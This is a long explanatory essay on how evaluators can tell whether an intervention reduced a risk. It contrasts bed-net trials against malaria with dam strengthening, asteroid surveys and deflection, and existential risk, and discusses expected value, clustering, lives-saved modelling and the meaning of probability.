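# How to tell whether an intervention reduced a single, unobservable risk

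## Two programmes that save the same expected number of lives

Impact evaluators try to find out afterwards what an intervention changed, whether it was a vaccine, a law, a flood wall or an arms treaty. Often the intervention was meant to make some harm less probable. Nobody can observe a probability, so evaluators have to infer a change in it from what people do observe, mostly deaths, accidents and their absence.

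How much the evaluator can learn depends on how the risk is spread across people. One child can die of malaria while the child next door stays well, so 100,000 children face close to 100,000 separate risks. People living below a dam face a single shared risk, because one event, the dam bursting, would drown all of them or not happen and drown none. Human extinction is the extreme case of a single shared risk, and efforts to make it less likely are the hardest to evaluate.

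Two invented programmes illustrate the difference numerically. The net programme gives insecticide-treated bed nets to 100,000 children. A net lowers each child's probability of dying during the programme period from 1.0% to 0.8%. The dam programme pays engineers to strengthen a dam above a town of 20,000 people, all of whom would die if it failed. The works lower the dam's probability of failing during the period from 10% to 9%.

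Write p0 for the probability of the harm without the intervention and p1 for its probability with the intervention. The usual way to compare the programmes is by expected value, a probability-weighted average: multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. For the town without the works, that means a 10% probability of 20,000 deaths and a 90% probability of none, or 2,000 expected deaths. With the works the figure is 1,800. In general, where N people all face the same probability of death, a programme saves N × (p0 − p1) lives in expectation:

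- nets: 100,000 × (0.010 − 0.008) = 200
- dam: 20,000 × (0.10 − 0.09) = 200

Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an expected value is always relative to a particular set of probabilities. The probabilities used here are invented, like the rest of the example. The expected value also ignores whether the deaths would come singly or all together, which is why two such different programmes can save the same expected 200 lives.

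| | Net programme | Dam programme |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| p0 | 1.0% for each child | 10% for the whole town |
| p1 | 0.8% for each child | 9% for the whole town |
| Expected deaths without the programme | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths with it | 800 | 1,800 |
| Expected lives saved | 200 | 200 |
| Death counts that can actually occur | any number, very probably close to 800 | 0 or 20,000 |

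### What an evaluator sees afterwards

She sees about 800 deaths in the net programme. If she has also followed 100,000 similar children without nets, she sees about 1,000 deaths among them. Chance moves each total by a few dozen, which is small compared with the gap of 200. A bad rainy season could move both totals by more, so she needs to follow both groups through the same season.

Researchers have run real trials of this kind. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a review of trials from 1987 to 2001, pooled five trials with 200,833 participants that compared treated nets with no nets. Child deaths from all causes were 17% lower with the nets, which comes to 5.6 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 7.6). The invented programme has a similar proportional effect (a fifth fewer deaths) but a smaller absolute effect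 (two lives per 1,000 children) because its children start from a lower risk.

In the dam programme, she will very probably see a standing dam and no deaths. The probability of this outcome is 91% with the works and 90% without them, so she learns almost nothing from it about whether the works did any good. No town could actually see the 1,800 expected deaths or the 200 expected lives saved, because either 20,000 people die or nobody does, and the works save either 20,000 people or nobody. If the dam fails, she will find 20,000 dead below a dam that engineers had just strengthened. That would look like proof of a botched job, but a programme that did exactly what it promised would still end this way about one time in eleven.

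In the second case, she lacks the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. Every evaluation needs some estimate of it. According to The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life*, analysts valuing a reduction in mortality risk must first estimate the change attributable to the policy, compared with conditions without the policy. The children without nets stand in for those conditions in the net programme, but the dam's counterfactual is the same dam in the same years of rain without the new concrete, which nobody will ever see.

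Both sets of 200 lives are "statistical" lives, sums of small reductions in many people's probability of death. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) distinguishes predictable statistical lives, such as those in the net programme, from unpredictable ones, such as those in the dam programme.

### Three questions about whether it worked

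Someone who asks whether the dam programme worked may want to know whether it lowered the probability of failure from p0 to p1, whether the dam still stands but would have failed without it, or whether it was worth doing given its cost and what else the money could have bought.

For the nets, one comparison largely answers all these questions. If 200 fewer children died in the group with nets than in a similar group without them, the nets lowered the risk and changed the outcome. The evaluator can divide the cost by 200 to get a cost per life saved and compare it with that of other programmes. She cannot identify which children would have died without the nets, but for most purposes she does not need to.

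The dam is different because whether the works lowered the probability of failure and whether they prevented a failure can have different answers. If the engineers raise the spillway so that the dam can survive a great flood, and no great flood comes, they have lowered the probability without changing the outcome. Or they might seal a leak but weaken the foundations by drilling, so that on balance the probability of failure rises from 10% to 11%. If the leak would have brought the dam down that winter, and the foundations hold, the works saved the town even though they were a mistake given everything a competent engineer could have known.

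Whether an intervention was worth its cost is a separate question from whether it reduced the risk and whether the disaster happened. A town council that paid a fair price for a real reduction in the risk of a dam failure decided well even if the dam fails the next spring. A council may also have decided badly despite getting the full percentage point of risk reduction, if the same money spent on bed nets would have saved 400 lives in expectation.

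Much of this depends on whether we judge ex ante, by what people knew before the outcome, or ex post, by the outcome as well. Greaves gives an extreme example of how the two can differ. Someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay affects which people are later conceived, and through a chain of events nobody could have foreseen, a permanent totalitarian regime takes over the world a century later. Helping the stranger deprived humanity of most of its future, so it was disastrous ex post. But there was no reason against it ex ante, since for all anyone could tell, declining to help was just as likely to lead to the same disaster.

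Expected value is an ex ante measure, so the dam programme's figure of 200 lives depends on the probabilities at the time of the decision. It does not become 20,000 or zero because the dam is still standing. An evaluator who reports only the outcome therefore leaves out what the council could decide about. Reporting only the expected value means taking p0 and p1 on trust, when checking them is a large part of an evaluation's purpose.

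### What an existential risk adds to the dam

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term an early definition: for Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, it covers any risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The version that most later writers cite comes from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and speaks of *premature* extinction. Greaves explains why the adjective matters: humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down. It follows that p0 and p1 mean little for an existential risk until somebody attaches a period to them, such as the next hundred years. (The same goes for dams, none of which lasts for ever.)

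The same arithmetic applies to human extinction as to the dam. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at a time, which gives room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10^16 × 10^−8 lives in expectation, or a hundred million. This result depends on counting lives that would never begin as losses, which some theories of population ethics don't do. But anyone who does count them will think a minute change in probability is worth a great deal of effort. The more lives are at stake, the smaller the change that can justify the work, and the harder that change is for the evaluator to detect. At the dam, even a change of one full percentage point barely affected what she could observe.

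She also lacks two things that she had at the dam. One is the ability to look at other cases. An engineer who doubts the 9% can study other dams, though he would need many of them. Among 1,000 similar dams, half of them strengthened, he should expect 50 failures in the plain half and 45 in the strengthened half, and about one time in three, chance alone would shift that gap of five by more than nine failures. A long enough register of dams would still settle the matter. But there is only one world, with one history, so nobody can compare what happens to humanity with and without the intervention.

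The past provides limited evidence about existential risks. Our species has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which Bostrom takes as good evidence that they are unlikely to wipe us out in the next hundred. He gives more weight to risks from new technology, which have no such record. We can learn something about a large meteor impact from smaller ones, but he writes that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent of any size.

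So even p0 has to be estimated. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) collected 67 published claims about such probabilities, which covered 13 kinds of hazard and relied on a range of methods. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20% for the total risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, but that they rested heavily on subjective judgement. An evaluator who wants to detect a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point therefore has to start from a baseline that is uncertain by ten percentage points or more.

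Extinction also leaves no outside observers. When a dam fails, people from elsewhere count the dead and examine the breach, and engineers change how they build the next one. Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would survive the error to learn from it. He also argues that betting odds cannot show how likely people think extinction is, because a person who bet on extinction could never collect. Anyone evaluating a programme against extinction will find humanity alive, whether p1 was one in a million or one in two.

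Existential catastrophes that leave survivors bring a further difficulty, because the survivors may be unable to tell that the catastrophe has happened. Anyone can check whether a dam has failed. But Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful technology, and only its inner circle knows that it can never be removed. Everybody else reasonably hopes that the resistance will win in their lifetimes. The catastrophe has happened, yet billions of people living through it would be right, on their evidence, to think that it probably has not. An evaluator in such a case could not determine whether the catastrophe had happened, let alone what had changed the outcome.

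## How an effect on many separate risks is measured

To find out whether the nets worked, an evaluator needs two death counts and some idea of how far chance alone could have pushed them apart. In the net programme she expects 800 deaths with nets and 1,000 in an equal group without. Suppose that the deaths are independent, meaning that one child's death makes no other child's death more or less likely. The number of deaths among n children who each face a probability p then has a variance (a measure of spread) of n × p × (1 − p):

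- without nets: 100,000 × 0.010 × 0.990 = 990
- with nets: 100,000 × 0.008 × 0.992 ≈ 794

For independent counts, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, about 1,784. Its square root, about 42 deaths, is the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far the gap she observes will differ from the true one by chance. The expected gap of 200 is about 4.7 standard errors. If the nets did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100,000 such comparisons. If she observes a gap of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 120 to 280 lives saved.

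### Why large numbers help

A child either dies or survives, so one child's outcome provides as little information about a 1% risk as one dam's does. Studying more children helps because, if their risks are independent, extra deaths in some places tend to partly offset shortfalls in others. The standard error therefore grows only with the square root of the number of children, while the gap in deaths grows in proportion to that number.

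| Children in each group | Expected deaths without nets | Expected deaths with nets | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 42 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 134 | 15 |

The table is based on the law of large numbers. If many independent events have the same probability, the proportion that happen gets closer to that probability as the number of events grows. Among 100,000 children with a 1% risk of dying, the observed death rate will be within about 0.03 percentage points of 1% two times in three. The death rate is therefore a very good estimate of the probability, even though nobody has observed the probability directly.

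A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If the children with bed nets also come from richer families, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. Researchers therefore prefer to assign nets at random, so that wealth, distance from a clinic and everything else that affects survival differ between the groups only by chance.

### When children share part of their risk

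In practice, children's risks are not fully independent, because children in the same village share mosquitoes, a clinic and a road that may flood. Statisticians measure this dependence with a within-cluster correlation, r. At r = 0, knowing that one child died does not help predict whether others in the village will die, and at r = 1, all the children in a village die or all survive.

The variance of a village's death count is the sum of the separate children's variances plus a contribution from every pair of children. A village of m children has m × (m − 1) ordered pairs, and each adds r × p × (1 − p). The total comes to m × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)r), which is the variance under independence multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. This multiplier is the design effect. Dividing the number of children by it gives the effective sample, the number of independent children who would carry the same information:

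effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

(The formula assumes clusters of equal size, the same correlation between any two children in a cluster, and none between clusters.)

If the 100,000 children in each group live in 100 villages of 1,000, and r is 0.001, the design effect is about 2, so each group provides about as much information as 50,000 independent children. The standard error rises from 42 to about 60, and the gap of 200 falls to 3.3 standard errors. When the risk is 1%, even this small correlation means that the villages' underlying risks have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, which is more than the nets' effect. If r is 0.01, the standard error rises to 140. The nets still save 200 children, but that gap is now only about 1.4 standard errors, so the evaluator can't confidently distinguish the effect from chance, even after following 200,000 children.

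Adding more children helps little unless they come from more villages. If all 100,000 belong to one cluster and r is 0.001, the effective sample is about 990, and adding children to that cluster will never raise it above 1,000. If r is 1 instead, the design effect equals the number of children and the effective sample is one. In the same way, the 20,000 inhabitants of the town below the dam amount to a single observation. Separate risks and a single shared risk are the two ends of one scale, and real health programmes are somewhere near the end with separate risks.

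### The trials of bed nets

Researchers testing bed nets had to deal with shared risks from the start. Of the 23 randomised trials in the latest version of the Cochrane review (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018), 21 assigned nets to whole clusters. The cluster was a village or larger area in 15 trials and a household in six. Where a trial's own analysis had ignored the clustering, the reviewers multiplied its standard error by the square root of the design effect, the same correction that turned 42 into 60 above. They also excluded four trials with only one cluster in each group as not truly randomised. With one village in each group, researchers can't distinguish an effect of the nets from any other difference between the villages.

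Five of the trials that compared treated nets with no nets counted child deaths. Four took place in highly malarious parts of sub-Saharan Africa. The fifth, in Myanmar, was so small that it carried 0.1% of the weight in the pooled result. The review's pooled result is the 17% fall in deaths reported earlier, from about 32.9 deaths a year per 1,000 children without nets to 27.3 with them. The reviewers rated this evidence as high-certainty. Severe malaria was also 44% less frequent with nets, and ordinary episodes of *falciparum* malaria, the deadliest form, were 45% less frequent, as one would expect if the nets prevented deaths by preventing malaria.

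The same review gives a less precise estimate where it has less data. Only two trials, with 25,389 participants, compared child deaths under treated and untreated nets. Their pooled estimate was a larger reduction, 33%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 64% fewer deaths to 23% more.

When people share a risk, an intervention can also benefit the comparison group. *The fabric of life*, a 2020 review of the field evidence, reports that treated nets in western Kenya also affected neighbouring places without them. If the children without nets live close enough to be protected too, the difference in deaths between the two groups will understate the nets' effect.

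### What the death counts leave open

Death counts do not show which children the nets saved, and the figure of 200 is the number of children saved minus any deaths the nets caused. The counts would be the same if the nets had saved 230 children and somehow caused the deaths of 30 others.

It is harder to tell whether the results of trials that ended in 2001 still hold, because mosquitoes in many countries have since become resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides on the nets. The Cochrane reviewers kept their rating because the evidence did not show that resistance makes much difference to children's health. Their support for this was indirect and came from experiments on mosquitoes, in which the advantage of treated nets over untreated ones shrank modestly as resistance rose but did not disappear. Manufacturers have responded to resistance by adding piperonyl butoxide to some nets. Evidence4Health's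 *Piperonyl butoxide (PBO) combined with pyrethroids in insecticide‐treated nets to prevent malaria* (2021) explains that this chemical blocks the enzyme that protects resistant mosquitoes. A new trial comparing nets with no nets would answer the question better, but researchers would have to leave some children unprotected to run it.

Some evidence comes from ordinary programmes. Lim, Fullman and colleagues (2011), in *Net Benefits*, used household surveys from several countries and found that child mortality fell substantially where net coverage grew. In a commentary on that study, *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs and Achieve What the Clinical Trials Predicted*, Eisele and Steketee (2011) concluded that routine programmes achieve what the trials predicted. Surveys cannot rule out that places which acquired nets were also improving in other ways, and these surveys are now 15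 years old. Every trial that measured child deaths did at least give nets to entire communities, as mass campaigns do, according to *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021) by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator.

Even if the percentage still holds, it saves fewer lives wherever child mortality has fallen since the trials.

### Saving the same child more than once

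A one-year death count also doesn't show how long the survivors live. A programme that protects the same children every year might save the same frail ones repeatedly, and counting each rescue as a new life would then overstate the number of lives saved. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* (2024) tries to estimate by how much. It works through the example of a programme that gives young children preventive malaria medicine every malaria season, then extends the reasoning to nets.

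In GiveWell's existing model, a million children each have a 0.5% risk of dying from malaria every year, and a medicine halves that risk. The medicine saves 2,500 lives a year, or 12,500 over five years, if it saves different children each year. In the worst case, it saves the same 2,500 children every year, and the true total is 80% lower.

GiveWell's best guess is that the original figure was only about 10% too high. One reason is that malaria kills mostly very young children. In the revised model the risk falls from 1.13% in the first year to 0.10% in the fifth, so most of the lives are saved early, when few children could already have been saved once. The other reason is that the children in most danger vary somewhat from year to year, for instance because malaria flares up in different places. GiveWell assumes that a fifth of the children saved in any year after the first were also saved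 the year before. This brings the five-year total to 11,131 lives, 11% below the original figure.

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the assumed overlap of one fifth, and nobody can observe the saved children to check it. GiveWell used children just discharged from hospital after severe illness as a stand-in. In one Kenyan study, 9.3% of under-fives hospitalised with severe anaemia died within a year of going home, compared with GiveWell's estimate of 0.35% for under-fives generally. GiveWell assumed from such figures that a saved child is about 40 times as likely as others to die the next year without treatment, which implies the 20% overlap. But children who have survived severe malaria may have some immunity or lasting damage from it, while a child whom the medicine kept well has neither. If the overlap is 40%, the overestimate doubles to 22%.

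Longer follow-up would be better evidence. A trial that ran for all five years would count each saved child once, because a child in an untreated comparison group can die only once. GiveWell found no follow-up of more than five years for the trials of the medicine, but it found six studies for nets. One followed children for 22 years. About 85% of those who had always slept under nets as young children reached the age of 22, compared with about 70% of those who never had. However, their families had chosen whether to use nets, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The other five studies followed up randomised trials until the children were between six and ten. None found that the deaths had merely moved to later childhood, though the comparison groups had received nets within two years. These results make the worst case look unlikely, but they give little reason to prefer 10% over,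 say, 20%.

### "Lives saved" as a modelled total

Most published totals of lives saved are modelled rather than found by comparing death counts. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a large international financier of health programmes, reported that the programmes it supports had saved 8.7 million lives between 2002 and mid-2012. *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* (McCoy, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) examines how that total was calculated. For nets, the Fund's analysts multiplied the number distributed by an assumed 0.73 young children under each, then by the country's child mortality rate, then by the 17% reduction in mortality found in the trials. They applied the same 17% in every country, whatever its pattern of disease, and published the total without a margin of error. An earlier paper on the same approach had given a margin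 of error for nets between 2003 and 2007, from 27,000 to 232,000 lives saved.

McCoy and colleagues thought the overall total was too high, mainly because of the figures for HIV and tuberculosis. They judged the errors in the figure for nets "uncertain, perhaps neutral", since optimistic assumptions about use may offset the omission of older children and adults. The tuberculosis figure depends heavily on the counterfactual. The Fund compared treatment with no treatment, although many countries were treating tuberculosis well before the Fund existed. Using estimated mortality rates from 1995 as the baseline would cut the figure to between a quarter and a third of its size.

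They also objected to the way the Fund assigned credit. In 2010 the programmes it supported accounted for 45% of the people on HIV treatment in poorer countries, while the Fund supplied about 10% of the money for HIV programmes there. The Fund and PEPFAR, the American government's HIV programme, also both counted the same 1.5 million patients in their results.

Aidspan, an organisation that monitors the Global Fund, reported at the time that the Fund's secretariat welcomed many of the recommendations in an earlier version of the critique and planned to help countries measure their results directly as well as model them. In 2014, a panel convened by the Fund advised it to stop counting patients twice when they received treatment for both HIV and tuberculosis.

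The dispute resumed when the total reached 27 million. In *On Results Reporting and Evidentiary Standards*, Friebel, Silverman and colleagues objected that the Fund's counterfactual assumed all work against the three diseases had stopped in 2000, that the estimate had no confidence interval, and that outsiders could not reproduce it. Baran and Garmaise (2019) collected the replies in *Global Fund’s new results reporting methodology critiqued as being “insufficiently rigorous”*. The Fund answered that it was reporting what countries and donors had achieved together, and was not claiming all the credit. Timothy Hallett and Katharina Hauck of Imperial College London, who disclosed that they had worked under contract for the Fund, defended the use of models because a net can protect people who do not sleep under it, which a simple count of nets would miss. They also saw no reason to assume that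 errors must inflate the total. Friebel replied that he accepted modelling but objected to models that outsiders could not inspect.

Hallett and Hauck make a good point about credit. If one donor pays the nurses, another buys the drugs and the government runs the clinic, and treatment would stop if any one of them withdrew, then each can truthfully say that the patient would have died without its money. The three claims are consistent, but adding them up would count the same patient three times. But a donor deciding where to send its next million needs to know what that million would change, and a joint total doesn't show this. To find out, an evaluator would have to estimate what governments and other donors would have paid for without the Fund, and the net trials provide no evidence about that.

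## What kind of probability is supposed to have moved

In the net programme, the evaluator could use each group's death rate as her estimate of the children's risk without asking what a risk is. At the dam she has no such rate. When the engineers tell her that they lowered the risk of failure by one percentage point, she first has to find out whether they mean a frequency, a chance or a credence.

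A frequency is the proportion of cases in a class that turn out a certain way. On this reading, the engineers are right if dams like this one fail 10% of the time without such works and 9% of the time with them.

A chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. If the engineers mean this, they are claiming that one particular dam has a weaker tendency to fail now that its concrete is thicker. Whether they are right does not depend on whether anyone can ever confirm it or how many engineers agree.

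A credence is a person's degree of belief, given their evidence. Greaves uses a stricter notion, evidential probability, which is roughly the credence a rational person would have given the same evidence.

An evaluator's credence in a dam failure can fall for reasons other than the engineers' work. Suppose an inspector finds the dam sounder than anyone thought. The evaluator's credence may drop from 10% to 9%, just as it might after a successful repair. To isolate the effect of the works, she should use the same evidence to judge how likely a failure is with them and how likely it would have been without them, then compare the two.

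### What a sky survey changes

People's beliefs about the risk from asteroids can change a great deal while the hazard stays the same. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to look for all near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, roughly 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA now counts 874 and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered, so the search is about 95% complete.

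The search for asteroids over 140 metres, which could devastate a region, has much further to go. NASA counts 11,373 found and about 14,000 still missing, so the search is 45% complete. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put it at about 40% in February 2026. Congress had set a target of 90% by 2020. NASA is now relying on NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to reach it. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives a launch date of 2028, two years later than first planned, and an estimate of 10 to 12 years for the telescope to meet the target.

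An invented example shows what such a search does to the probabilities. Astronomers begin with a credence of 1% that one asteroid from some population will hit the Earth this century. They track 90% of the population and find nothing on a collision course. If the dangerous asteroid was equally likely to be any of them, their new credence is:

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.001

Their credence has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%, and no asteroid has moved.

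They could not have counted on this fall in advance. There was a 0.9% probability that they would find an asteroid heading for the Earth, which would have raised their credence to nearly 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible results average exactly the 1% they started with. This is true of any investigation by a rational person, so a rational funder cannot expect a survey, on average, to make an impact seem less likely.

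In February 2025 astronomers' credence that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 went up, although the asteroid stayed on the same path. NASA put the probability at 2.2% on 16 February, 2.6% on the 17th and 3.1% on the 18th, according to figures reproduced in Inquisitr's *NASA Scientists Warn 15,000 Unaccounted ‘City Killer’ Asteroids*. Further observations then ruled the impact out. NASA JPL's *Next Asteroid Close Approaches* explains that astronomers compute the orbit that best fits all the observations so far, and that this orbit becomes much more accurate as they add more.

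NASA was careful on this point in an older statement about the 140-metre search, which said that a complete catalogue would eliminate 99% of the risk from "an asteroid undetected before impact". A survey does reduce the risk of being taken by surprise, but that is different from the risk of being hit.

### What a deflection changes

In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Dimorphos had been taking 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, and the collision shortened that by 33 minutes, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). The mission's leaders had aimed to shorten the orbit by 73 seconds, according to Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit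 around the sun*.

The collision also slowed the pair's motion around the Sun. In *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection*, Makadia, Eggl and colleagues (2026) used radar and observations of the asteroids passing in front of stars to measure a change of 11.7 micrometres per second, give or take 1.3. This was the first measurement of a human effect on an orbit around the Sun. Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid's orbital path around the sun* converts the change to about 370 metres a year.

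Unlike the dam's evaluator, these researchers had a counterfactual. Undisturbed orbits are so predictable that the researchers could calculate where the asteroids would have been without the collision and compare that with where they actually were.

They know less about why the push was so strong. The momentum that Dimorphos gained is its mass multiplied by its change in velocity, which was 2.7 millimetres per second along its orbit, according to *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026). Part of that momentum came from the spacecraft and part from the recoil as debris flew off. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) reports that the debris contributed significantly more than the spacecraft, but this calculation relied on an assumed density for Dimorphos. The European Space Agency's Hera probe, whose first findings were presented in November 2026,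 is there partly to determine the mass. Engineers need that figure to predict how another asteroid would respond.

Didymos was not going to hit the Earth, so DART changed an orbit without preventing an impact. It gave people good reason to be more confident that the method would work on an asteroid heading for the Earth. But Nancy Chabot, the planetary scientist who led DART, has said that no second spacecraft is waiting and that nobody could have deflected an asteroid like 2024 YR4 if it had been on course for the Earth.

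Surveys and deflection are much more useful together. Suppose that, in the invented example, a deflection mission succeeds 80% of the time once astronomers have found the asteroid.

- Probability that an asteroid is coming and astronomers find it: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%
- Probability that the mission then prevents the impact: 0.9% × 0.8 = 0.72%
- Remaining probability of an impact: 1% − 0.72% = 0.28%

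The spacecraft needs the survey to find its target, and the survey can't prevent an impact by itself. Together they lower the risk by 0.72 percentage points. If the astronomers then find no threatening asteroid, the spacecraft stays on the ground and changes nothing, but the 0.72 figure was still correct on the evidence they had at the start.

An asteroid's path over a century is nearly fixed in advance, so the chance of an impact was always close to 0 or close to 1. The programme cut that chance from almost 100% to 20% if an asteroid was coming and astronomers could find it, and had no effect if none was coming. The reduction of 0.72 percentage points is an average over possibilities that the astronomers could not tell apart, so it does not describe the change in risk from any particular asteroid.

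### Chance in a deterministic world

The same may be true of the dam. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the present state of the world determines whether the dam will fail. The chance of failure is then either 0 or 1, with or without the works. The works might prevent a failure, cause one or make no difference, but they could not lower the chance from 10% to 9%. Even if the laws are indeterministic, random events among atoms need not add up to a 10% chance of the dam failing.

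Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Greaves cites Jonathan Schaffer for the view that the only real chances are those in the most fundamental description of the world. She disagrees and, following Luke Glynn, holds that higher-level theories have real chances of their own. A fair coin has, in a useful sense, a one-half chance of landing heads, even if a physicist who knew the position of every atom could predict the toss. She similarly allows that a good theory of political systems might include a chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

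This view makes sense of the engineers' claim. Their theory describes a dam by its age, materials, spillway and the floods on its river, and gives dams of that description a chance of failing. When the engineers enlarge the spillway, they change a feature that this chance depends on and so reduce the risk, even if physics had already settled what would happen.

But the size of the reduction depends on the theory. A theory that ignores seepage will give this dam a different chance from one that includes it. Greaves sees a similar difficulty in defining existential catastrophe by such chances, because chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels and it's unclear which should count. Perhaps one level is privileged, or perhaps a chance is always relative to a level. She leans towards evidential probability instead, mainly because chances that vary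 with the level of description seem unhelpfully complicated.

### The reference class problem

Frequencies have the same problem, which philosophers have known about for much longer. Suppose that in a period of this length, 1% of all large dams fail, 4% of earth dams fail, and 10% of old earth dams that leak fail. The town's dam belongs to all three classes, so its probability of failing could be any of these figures. The narrowest class seems the most relevant, but if the evaluator keeps adding details, she ends up with a class containing only this dam, where the frequency of failure will be either 0 or 1.

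The reference class problem affects the estimated benefit as well as the baseline. Engineers mostly strengthen dams they are worried about, so strengthened dams might fail more often than dams in general. An evaluator who compared those two classes could then wrongly conclude that strengthening a dam makes it more likely to fail.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this problem affects the main rivals to the frequency definition of probability, at least in the versions that give any guidance about what to believe. People usually treat it as a problem only for the frequency definition. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The probability of failure given that this is an old earth dam that leaks can have a definite value, and so can the probability given only that it is a dam. There need not be a further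 fact about which of them is *the* probability. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because the town council still has to choose a figure to act on.

Switching to credences does not avoid the choice either. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's credences, whatever she takes probability to be.

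The problem is milder when there are many cases. If one model gives 10,000 children a 1% risk of dying and another gives them 2%, the first predicts about 100 deaths and the second about 200, so the evaluator can count the deaths and discard the worse model. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues more generally that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for any individual case. A single shared risk is an individual case, so this limit applies to it.

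For human extinction, the choice of class can change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its risk of dying out in any given century is about 0.01%. Bostrom reported estimates of 10 to 20%, though these included catastrophes short of extinction. A defender of the higher estimates would reply that humans, unlike other mammals, build nuclear weapons. But humans are the only species that does, and they haven't died out, so that class has no extinctions from which to estimate a rate.

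The most useful reading of "we lowered the risk" in a case like this is a difference between two evidential probabilities, with frequencies and scientific theories serving as evidence for both. Whoever makes the claim then has to say whose evidence it relies on. If the evaluator later learns that the contractor used bad cement, the works may have lowered the probability by one percentage point on the council's evidence but by almost nothing on hers.

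### When the loss of prospects is itself the catastrophe

Everyone agrees on what counts as a failure of the dam, but what counts as an existential catastrophe can itself depend on probabilities. Greaves considers an ex post definition, on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, and an ex ante definition, which replaces value with expected value. She suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

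She tests the definitions on a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has a 99% probability of lasting until humanity dies out. Suppose that the regime falls after 30 years and humanity recovers. On the ex post definition, no existential catastrophe occurred, but on the ex ante definition, one occurred on the day the regime took power, because humanity lost nearly all of its prospects that day. The regime's fall was a second event, an "existential eucatastrophe", which restored them. Under the ex ante definition, the town council would record the dam as having failed on the day its probability of failing reached 99%.

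An evaluator using the ex ante definition therefore can't conclude from humanity's survival that no existential catastrophe has occurred. She needs to know how probable the bad outcomes were at the time. If an all-out nuclear war would have destroyed everything of value in humanity's future, then on Kennedy's odds the Cuban Missile Crisis removed between a third and a half of that future's expected value. That is well short of the 90% standard, but someone who adopted the 50% standard and thought Kennedy slightly too optimistic would have to say that an existential catastrophe took place in October 1962 and that people reversed it within days.

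The ex ante definition also has to distinguish bad news from bad events. In the secret dictatorship described earlier, only the rulers know that nobody can ever remove them. If the public found out, the expected value of the future would fall sharply on the public's evidence, although the regime did the real damage when it took over. A definition that updates on the discovery would count the discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which means asking how things would go if the discovery happened but its causes stayed as they were. If the public wrongly came to believe that the regime was permanent, their prospects would be as good as before. Similarly, deleting a dangerous asteroid from NASA's catalogue would not make anyone safer.

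Looking back adds another complication. If everybody has known about a takeover for years, their present probabilities already take it into account, so supposing that it happened does not lower them. One reply Greaves offers is to use the evidence from just before the event. The dam's evaluator has to do the same for p0 and p1, because once the period is over and the dam is still standing, everyone's credence that it failed is zero, however good or bad the works were.

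## What one outcome shows about a single risk

To judge how strong the evidence from a dam's survival or failure is, the evaluator estimates how probable that outcome was if the works helped and how probable it was if they didn't. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

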